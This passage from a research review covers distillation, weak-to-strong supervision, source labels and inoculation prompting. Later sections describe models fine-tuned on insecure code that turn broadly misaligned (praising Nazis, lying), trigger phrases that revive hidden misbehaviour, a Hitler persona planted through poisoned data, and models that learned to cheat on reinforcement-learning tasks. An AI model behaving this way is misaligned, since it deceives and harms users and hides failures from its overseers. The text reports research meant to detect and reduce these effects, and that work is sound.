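Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which reasoning suits which student. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point in a teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The rank of the teacher's token is its place in the student's list, with 1 for the most likely. Its surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The rank-surprisal ratio of an answer is

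ratio = sum of min(rank, 100) / sum of surprisal

and a low ratio is better. Three single tokens show how it works:

- The student gives the token a probability of 0.9 and ranks it first. Its surprisal is 0.11 and its ratio is 9.5. The student learns almost nothing, because it would have written this token anyway.
- The student gives the token a probability of 0.1 and ranks it second. Its surprisal is 2.3 and its ratio is 0.87.
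- The student gives the token a probability of 0.0001 and ranks it 80th. Its surprisal is 9.2 and its ratio is 8.7. The token is new to the student but unlike anything it would write.

The measure therefore favours reasoning that the student probably would not have produced but that is close to something it might have. Its correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues then selected, from 33 candidate answers to each problem, the one with the lowest ratio for the student being trained. The 3B student scored 34.8 after training on these answers and 27.9 after training on answers picked at random. For four of the five students, training on the selected answers worked better than training on those of the best single teacher. The measure is somewhat sensitive to the cap on rank, since lowering it from 100 to 50 reduces the average correlation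 to 0.70. The researchers tested the measure almost entirely on mathematics.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested more directly whether a student can follow a correct solution. They showed the student the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the solution and had it complete the rest. On the same 1,000 solutions, a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9 per cent for one with 4 billion. A small student can therefore fail to follow a teacher's correct solution to the end, much as beginners do when human experts misjudge which steps are hard.

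### When the stronger teacher is the better choice

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, doubt that this mismatch should worry engineers much. Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025) had found that small students often learned better from weaker teachers, but their experiments left out how well each student did before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that baseline, they found that most of the students had become worse at mathematics, so the original comparison had mainly ranked teachers by how much they worsened their students' performance.

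Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore switched to 15 reasoning tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets, on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They also stopped limiting the data to problems that both teachers solved, and let each teacher contribute every problem it got right, as it would in practice.

Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher when distillation improves the student at all and the teachers differ substantially, but their results support it less uniformly than this advice might suggest. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, training helped on eleven tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the smaller teacher. When one teacher wrote short reasoning and a stronger one wrote long reasoning, the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the weaker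 teacher on only two of ten tasks. Where the teachers differed greatly in ability, as in word sorting, the stronger teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's. Most of the results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task.

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, whose teachers each supplied 5,000 answers regardless of skill. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' word-sorting and bracket-closing tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples as the weaker one. When they went back to using only problems that both teachers had solved, most of the stronger teacher's advantage on those two tasks disappeared. Its expertise had helped mainly by producing more usable examples, rather than by making each example better. The students also differed. Yang and colleagues' students had only gone through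 initial training, so they had more to gain from almost any teacher, and some were larger than their teachers.

A stronger teacher is also not stronger on every problem. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a teacher's score on competition mathematics by about 26 points (*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*). Two students that learned from the improved teacher gained 7.9 and 13.4 points. Before training, the researchers compared teacher and student on 7,496 problems, with eight attempts each.

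| Who did better before training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, and the student never succeeded | 23% | 7% |
| Teacher, but the student sometimes succeeded | 54% | 36% |
| Neither | 19% | 49% |
| Student | 4% | 8% |

For the larger student, the teacher had no visible advantage on more than half the problems. The researchers skipped those, and trained the student one way on problems it never solved and another way on problems it sometimes solved. On average, this beat the other methods they tried, and the gain came from tailoring the training rather than from skipping problems. A student that never solves a problem needs to see steps it would not have tried, while one that sometimes solves it mainly needs to stop making particular bad choices.

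### Training a model to teach

Developers usually train a teacher to solve problems and then hope that its reasoning is instructive. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained one to explain. Their teacher has 7 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a problem together with its solution, and writes an explanation that connects the two.
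2. The researchers put this explanation where the student's own reasoning would go, and measure how probable the correct solution then is according to the student.
3. They check every step of the explanation by comparing the teacher's probabilities for each token with those of the student, which has not seen the solution.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write explanations that score well on both counts.

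The score is

reward = log-probability of the solution − λ × gap between teacher and student

The gap is the KL divergence between their predictions, and λ sets its weight. Both terms combine an average over tokens with the value for the worst single token, so that averaging over a long explanation doesn't mask one large leap.

One of the paper's problems is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more. An explanation that opens with "the range is everything from 4 upwards" would make the solution very probable, but the student would not have expected that opening, so the gap is large. The teacher scores better by explaining that x⁴ and 4x² are never negative, are both zero when x is zero, and grow without limit.

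The first term resembles the rule for showing in Ho and colleagues' model, where a teacher favours whatever would lead an observer to the truth. The student here learns by plain imitation, with no assumption that it is being taught, so any gain comes from the teacher.

Cetin and colleagues compared their small teacher with DeepSeek-R1, using the same problems. Another model had tidied up R1's reasoning, while the small teacher's explanations went to the students unedited. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

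| Student | Training examples | Before distillation | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by the 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

These are small models of an older generation, so the differences within each row matter more than the absolute scores. DeepSeek-R1 averages 82.9 on these tests, while the 7B teacher began as a model that averages 39.2. The 7B model became the better teacher despite being a far weaker solver, even for students over four times its size. Its advantage was largest with few examples.

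The 7B student's margin of 2.9 points with 17,000 examples is modest. On one of the mathematics tests it is one extra problem solved out of 30, and over half of the margin comes from the science test. The researchers found stronger evidence by generating 16 explanations of each problem, ranking them by the reward, and training a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations, which came from the teacher before its reinforcement learning, gave 90 per cent of the improvement that R1's reasoning gave. The small model could already write good explanations some of the time, and the reward could identify them.

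The teacher had the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that a teacher can do without correct knowledge. An answer key is also not enough to make a teacher's guidance good. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes a teacher that used a private outline of the reasoning to guide a student's attempts. Some of the teacher's continuations corrected errors, but others referred to "the private reasoning DAG", the outline that the student could not see. The paper concludes that the guidance introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors. Cetin and colleagues' penalty for implausible steps is meant to prevent such shortcuts.

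A small change in a teacher's style can make its student worse, even if the teacher is just as accurate. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same 8B model, one with a penalty for long answers. The two were about equally accurate, averaging 58.98 and 58.92 on ten mathematics tests, but the penalised teacher's answers were about 14 per cent shorter. They then trained a 4B student on its own attempts, using the teacher's preferences to decide which tokens of a correct attempt to reinforce most. The student averaged 58.96 with the ordinary teacher and 56.88 with the terse one, which led to lower scores on nine of the ten tests. Wang and colleagues think the terse teacher discouraged intermediate steps that a smaller model still needs.

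Longer reasoning from a teacher does not always produce a better student, though. In the spacecraft study, the two teachers that wrote the longest reasoning produced students that failed altogether, while the nine that wrote less all produced usable students.

A student model's test scores can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation raised an 8B model's accuracy on 1,273 medical questions from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent, when the most common of its 64 answers to each question was scored. But the share of its reasoning steps that contained a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent of the teacher's steps. An example of such an error is ruling out a disease because a common but inessential symptom is missing. The student had learned to reach the teacher's answers without learning to reason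 as soundly, which a developer who checked only the answers would have missed.

### Chess models that outplay their players

A student can also end up better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. The models never received the rules or the board positions. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000 and another only from players rated up to 1,300, but both played at a rating of about 1,500.

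They did so only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among the moves it has learned, like the noise in a modelled cook's choices. At temperature 1 the model plays each move about as often as the players did, while near zero it almost always plays their most common move.

Suppose two of five players find the winning move in some position and the other three each make a different mistake. A model that copies the group plays the winning move 40 per cent of the time. Near temperature zero, it plays the winning move every time because no single mistake is as common, which in effect amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that without lowering the temperature, a model that copies a group perfectly can't beat the group's best member, at least if all the members face the same positions, because the model's average result is the average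 of theirs.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-rated model's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, presumably those where many players blunder.

A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays like a 1,500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. The moves in the third model's training data varied less, which fits this explanation, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions.

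### When averaging removes mistakes

Voting works when novices make different mistakes but fails when they share one. If four in five cooks rinse their chicken, a model that copies them rinses 80 per cent of the time, and the same model always rinses at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature, which produced a chess model stronger than the weak players it learned from, makes this error more frequent.

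*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases using facts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave wrong answers that rarely matched one another.

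Real novices often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model can still learn the truth if people write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, they prove that the model can outperform both only if, averaged over the test questions,

(a's quality − b's quality) × (a's share of the text − b's share) > 0

Each expert must therefore tend to write a larger share of the text on the questions they answer better. Suppose seven home cooks think chicken should be rinsed and three food-safety inspectors know it shouldn't. If everyone writes one post, 70 per cent of the posts recommend rinsing. If each inspector writes ten posts and each home cook still writes one, 30 of the 37 posts are right. The model doesn't need source labels for this, but the home cooks must write relatively little on the subject. In the experiments, the model became accurate only with many experts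 who mostly stuck to subjects they understood.

Models can also combine what different people know. If one expert knows who a person's mother is and another knows where that woman was born, a model trained on data from both may be able to give the mother's birthplace. A vote between the experts can't do this, since neither could answer alone.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The chess models started with no knowledge of the game. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead studied how much a poor teacher can help a student model that already knows a great deal. They wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

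They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of it on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older. With an extra term in training that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 per cent.

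Burns and colleagues think that the weak labels mainly show the strong model which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it the task. A student that can already tell whether a review is favourable only needs to learn that this is what it is being asked to do. The result may therefore be too optimistic about human teachers, because GPT-4 had learned from human text in which people had already shown how to do most of these tasks. GPT-4 may also have been poor at predicting the mistakes of a GPT-2-sized model, whereas a model trained on human text could become very good at predicting human mistakes, and copy them.

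The method did worst on reward modeling, the part of RLHF that predicts which chatbot answers people prefer. No technique in the paper worked consistently across all the tasks.

Later work has mostly tried to explain the effect or close the remaining gap. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories relied on the student having more capacity than its teacher, on training that restrains it more, or on ending training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns that too much training on weak labels makes a student overfit to them. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict, from a model's internal activity, which of the weak teacher's labels are likely to be correct.

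Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes reach the student when its predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the simplest case,

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that it can represent

Suppose a student estimates house prices from floor area alone. One teacher prices houses with red doors £20,000 too high and all others £20,000 too low. If half the doors are red and door colour is unrelated to size, the student can't represent this mistake, and it averages out with enough examples. Another teacher prices every square metre £200 too high, which is also a £20,000 error for a house of 100 square metres. The student learns all of this error, even though the two teachers may look equally accurate.

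Li and Cai show that comparing several teachers can't reveal a mistake they all share. If two teachers both overprice every square metre by £200, the error cancels when one valuation is subtracted from the other, however many houses they value. Somebody has to supply some correct prices. The number needed to choose between the teachers depends on how much uncertainty remains, given the unlabelled data, about which teacher's student would do better. It need not grow with the size of the student. Pan and colleagues' robot method similarly relied on a few checks by a real expert.

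## Language-model experiments on who produced the data and why

Most of the text that language models learn from doesn't show how much its writer knew or what the writer was trying to do. Several experiments add this information without changing the recorded behaviour, then test whether the model learns something different. It often does, but what it learns may depend on whether it is given the same information again when someone uses the model.

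### Experts alone and experts correcting novices

In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on simulated walks across a 20 × 20 grid. A walk gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each ordinary step and 20 for each step into a hazard. Some models trained only on walks by an expert, which always took the best path. Others trained on walks started by a novice, which had the goal's location but ignored the hazards. If the novice spent two moves in a row inside a hazard, the expert took over and finished the walk, but it didn't step in if the novice missed the hazards.

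Each model trained on 100,000 walks and then had to complete new ones, given only a start and a goal. The researchers used three sets of 320 test walks:

- In safe trials, the novice's route happens to avoid every hazard. Both kinds of model generally did well.
- In hazardous trials, the novice's route crosses a hazard. Models trained on the expert generally went around it. Models trained on corrected novices reached the goal but did not learn to avoid the hazard.
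- In recovery trials, the walk starts inside a hazard, where an expert would never be. Models trained on the expert failed to produce even a valid path. Models trained on corrected novices found the best path in some trials and a valid one in more.

These models therefore learned something from corrections that was missing from perfect demonstrations, as did the robots that learned to hang up mugs. But the models also copied the mistakes that came before the corrections.

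### What a label adds

Yu and colleagues then added source labels. One symbol marked each point where the novice began acting, and another marked each point where the expert did, including when the expert took over from a novice. The symbols had no meaning beforehand, so a model had to learn from the data what kind of behaviour followed each one.

The labels helped most when few walks were entirely the expert's. In one dataset, only 500 of the 100,000 walks were the expert's from start to finish. Models trained on the labelled version and cued with the expert symbol took the best path in about 30 per cent of hazardous trials, while models trained without labels almost never did. The success rate of the models without labels rose in proportion to the expert's share of the walks, because nothing indicated which behaviour they should produce.

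Some of the benefit came from the corrections. The researchers made comparison datasets with the same number of expert walks and the same kind of labels, but in which the novice's mistakes went uncorrected. When the expert's share was 5 per cent or less, models learned more from the corrected novices. Corrected walks were about 6 per cent longer, but the advantage remained after the researchers equalised the amount of data. Seeing an expert escape hazards apparently helped the models learn to avoid them.

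The labelled models failed entirely without the expert cue, because they had come to depend on a symbol to predict what came next. Hiding some of the labels during training let the models do as well without a cue as models trained on unlabelled data, and they still did better with one. But when the expert supplies 0.5 per cent of the walks, models trained on unlabelled data succeed only about once in 200 attempts, so a developer who labels training data this way still has to make sure that the cue is present when people use the model.

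The expert in these walks corrects a novice, but it doesn't choose its path to inform anyone watching, so the labels indicate task expertise and not an intent to teach. The models were also tiny, with about 17.6 million parameters, and they learned a separate grid each time. It is unclear whether labels would help as much with data such as forum threads in which experienced programmers correct beginners.

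### Web addresses as source labels

Developers have tried a rougher source label, the web address, at much larger scale. They put each document's address in front of its text during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses, averaged over nine tests. Labels giving a document's topic and format, or a score for its educational quality, did not noticeably speed up training.

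*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled website addresses worked as well as readable ones. A scrambled address shows which documents belong together but not, for example, that they come from an encyclopedia, so the benefit may not come from the model learning which websites to believe. The paper suggests, as a preliminary hypothesis, that models may use this grouping to give more weight to useful sources. It also credits grouping by topic with part of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the other study, where topic labels produced no speed-up.

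More specific source labels seem to help more. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), the website's name alone improved results, but the full URL improved them further. If the labels helped only by indicating how reliable a site was, the rest of the URL should have added little. These experiments are good evidence that labels make training more efficient, but weak evidence that models learn which sources are reliable.

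### Whether models learn to favour reliable sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. The model saw definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. After one string the definition always agreed with the answers, so xyz turned out to have been a queen. After the other it never did.
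2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, again marked with the two strings, but no questions about them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more often as if a definition were true when that definition carried the previously reliable string. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, since there were no answers to get right. The first stage had changed how much the model later learned from each source.

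The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with the size of the model. But when each string was a correct guide 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true definitions from the usually unreliable one. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions marked with a string it had never seen than on those marked with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

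Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that the model looks up the source when it answers. They could not tell from its internal activity which string had come with an alias. They found some evidence that the first stage instead leaves the model in a state where learning a definition from the reliable source also shifts its answers to related questions.

The appearance of authority mattered much less in a more realistic setting. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The model repeated and used the claim to about the same extent in every case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened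 the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered more.

These findings are compatible. In the alias experiment, thousands of examples showed that one string predicted true statements and another predicted false ones. In the cake experiment, all the new documents agreed, so the model did not have to choose between conflicting sources. A model may need evidence in its training data of how reliable a source is before that source's label changes what the model learns.

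Recognising a poor source also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced human ratings of reliability moderately well. But in *The SMeL Test* (2025), where models had to summarise from a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one, the unreliable source influenced some of every model's summaries. Those models are now old, and they read the sources in a prompt rather than training on them.

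### The same code for a different purpose

Even with information about who produced a behaviour, a learner may infer the wrong reason for it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots, training the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. In the data, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The resulting models misbehaved on subjects far from programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

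*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that work. One replaced the flawed code with secure code. The other kept the assistant's flawed answers but changed the user's messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second result is more striking because the assistant's behaviour was the same and only the reason for it had changed.

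Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user requests flawed code for a class, bad intentions are no longer needed to explain it. Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant would put flaws in 90 per cent of its programs and a well-meaning one would do so by accident in 1 per cent. When nobody has asked for flaws, the malicious assistant is 90 times as likely to write a flawed program, so such a program is strong evidence of malice. If a teacher asks for flaws, both assistants will supply them, and the same program is no longer evidence of malice.

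Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the classroom version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original. The stated purpose had affected how widely the models generalized from the training data, but not whether they learned to write insecure code.

### Inoculation prompting

The classroom control varied its wording across requests, but Tan and colleagues showed that a single fixed sentence can have a similar effect. They put an instruction to show the unwanted trait in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, then fine-tuned the model as usual and removed the instruction for testing.

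The simplest example uses mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to do both. When the training data include the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English and still often uses capitals. When the sentence is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

For the insecure code, the researchers used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour on ordinary questions. Training on answers that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also produced some misaligned behaviour, and the same prompt reduced that too.

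The classroom request and the sentence about malice both reduced the misbehaviour, although only the first gives the insecure code an innocent purpose and the second gives it a malicious one. An innocent purpose therefore can't be what matters. Both prompts give some reason for the flawed code, and there are two explanations of how that helps.

### Explaining away or reducing surprise

One possible explanation is that the prompt accounts for the apparent bad intent. If the system prompt says that the assistant is evil, the flawed code reflects that instruction, so training on it does less to make the model evil in general. Another is that the prompt makes the training data less surprising. Training changes a model more when the data differ from what it would have written anyway. A model told to be malicious is already more likely to write bad code, so training on such code changes it less.

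*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two. In simplified form, the pressure to adopt a behaviour is

log(probability in the training data / probability the model already gives it)

Suppose the training data always contain flawed code and the model would write it 1 per cent of the time. The pressure is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. If a prompt raises the model's probability of writing flawed code to 50 per cent, the pressure falls to ln(1/0.5), or 0.7. The prompt accounts for the difference, 3.9, because in this formula explaining the behaviour away means making it less surprising.

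Surprise is the more general explanation because the method also works for answering in Spanish, a behaviour that needs no excuse. Other results also suggest that the prompt has to make the behaviour more likely. A sentence about subtle errors in code protected against misbehaviour, but a similar sentence that mentioned code but no errors had no such effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts eliciting a trait more strongly also tend to inoculate against it better.

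Tan and colleagues used training to create a prompt of this kind. They first taught a small model to speak German after "You are Alice" and Spanish after "You are Bob", then trained it on more German answers, all following "You are Alice". The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first step, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. "You are Alice" states no purpose, but it kept the German from spreading because the model had already learned to expect German after it. The effect was weaker when the experiment used capital letters in place of German.

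Sometimes the prompt's meaning hardly seems to matter. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. It then named the owl its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. During training, adding a prompt about hating owls blocked this change, but adding one about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the numbers made the word "owl" more prominent in the model, whatever the attitude towards owls.

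### When the misbehaviour comes back

Both the classroom control and the inoculated models had passed tests made of ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions in forms that resembled the training data. They told the classroom models that the answer was for a class, was for legitimate purposes only, and would not intentionally contain errors.

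With this wording, GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time on average. When asked about gender roles, one replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with the same wording, so the prompt alone did not cause the misalignment. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent. Tan and colleagues had already seen a weaker version of the effect when they told a classroom model that they were teaching a class on cybersecurity.

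Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. The researchers either mixed insecure code with harmless conversations or trained on the conversations afterwards, then asked for answers formatted as Python code.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a class (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |
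| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.4% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Training can change a model's behaviour everywhere or only in contexts like those in the data, and these methods mainly remove the first kind of change. When something triggers the remaining change, it still affects behaviour beyond the subject of the training data. The models trained on code gave bad answers about other subjects as well as bad code.

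The triggers can be hard to guess. GPT-4.1 models that had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt also misbehaved after being told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Another experiment used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 harmless examples, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so after a similarly worded instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left fewer triggers, so the wording matters a good deal.

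An inoculation prompt may work partly by becoming a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misbehaviour in normal use also brought it back most strongly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour tended to put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

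Inoculation can still be worth using. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup where models had learned to cheat on their tasks. It may have helped that the models learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues tested both features on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the exact inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 11.6 per cent of other questions after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The rate still fell to 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning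 before training, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the drop. Neither feature eliminated misaligned replies, and training on its own outputs did little to reduce them in a third model, Qwen3-32B.

These results weaken the claim that stating a purpose corrects what a model learns. If the classroom models had learned only that teachers sometimes need examples of bad code, a mention of a class might have led them to write bad code, but it should not have led them to make sexist remarks. The stated purpose changed where the broad lesson applied, but it did not stop GPT-4.1 from learning that lesson. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary questions could miss this.

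### Cues of intent and reasoning about a teacher

A model can respond to signs of purpose without reasoning about anyone's purpose. A dog may sit when its owner picks up a treat without working out what the owner wants it to learn. A pragmatic learner also considers why a teacher chose the example.

The training experiments mostly support the simpler process. Arbitrary symbols worked as labels for experts, scrambled web addresses worked as well as readable ones, and "You are Alice" worked once the model had learned what to expect after it. A learner that reasoned about purpose should treat opposite instructions differently. Yet a prompt about hating owls blocked a preference for owls, and an instruction to avoid unexpected characters could bring one out. Meaning matters somewhat, since a prompt about errors in code worked and a similar one without errors did not. But the prompt about errors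 also made errors more likely, which is enough to explain its effect.

Models can nevertheless infer something about what a person wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who were sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, recorded just before they replied. When the message stated the wish, the classifier identified it almost perfectly, even in phrasings it had not trained on. When the message only implied the wish, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present, the classifier was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time.

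The models did not always act on this information. When people wanted recognition, one model with 3 billion parameters left out unrequested feedback only 65 per cent of the time. When researchers strengthened a related pattern in its internal activity, this rose to 98 per cent. Three of the six models showed such a gap, while the others usually left out the feedback without this intervention. A model may therefore contain information about a person's intent that has little influence on what it does.

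Kwon studied how models interpret messages rather than how they learn from training data, and the example of someone who wants praise for a birdhouse doesn't involve teaching. A closer test would train two copies of a model on the same two points inside a hidden rectangle. One copy would be told that the points were a random sample, and the other that a teacher had picked them to show the rectangle's size. If only the second copy drew its rectangle tightly around the points, and it had seen no earlier examples pairing teacher-picked points with tight rectangles, a learned cue would not easily explain the difference.

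## Records of how RLHF annotators are chosen and instructed

A source label requires a record of who produced the data and what they were trying to do. Two of the most detailed public records on RLHF annotators, whose judgments are used to train chatbots, are the papers OpenAI and Anthropic each published on their methods in 2022. The two companies chose and instructed their annotators in very different ways.

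### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement and an average writing score of 6, but didn't apply either cutoff strictly.

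OpenAI's screening test selected contractors who wrote well and judged answers much as its researchers did. It did not test knowledge of medicine, law or programming, and OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37 per cent had a master's degree and none had a doctorate.

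OpenAI's researchers gave contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors had to work out what the customer who wrote each prompt wanted, then judge whether the answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness first when producing training data, but were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. A careful contractor could therefore choose a helpful but risky answer when producing training data and reject the same answer in the final evaluations.

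The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made people more consistent, though the two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the company began with experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 20 of whom produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations with the model and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote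 well would also judge answers well.

Anthropic did not remove workers for disagreeing with its researchers, who later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers had also tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the better answer was harder to identify. Selecting for agreement could therefore have removed the workers who asked the hardest questions.

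On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model trained on these workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One would expect this if some of the workers' mistakes were random and averaged out, as the blunders of weak chess players did.

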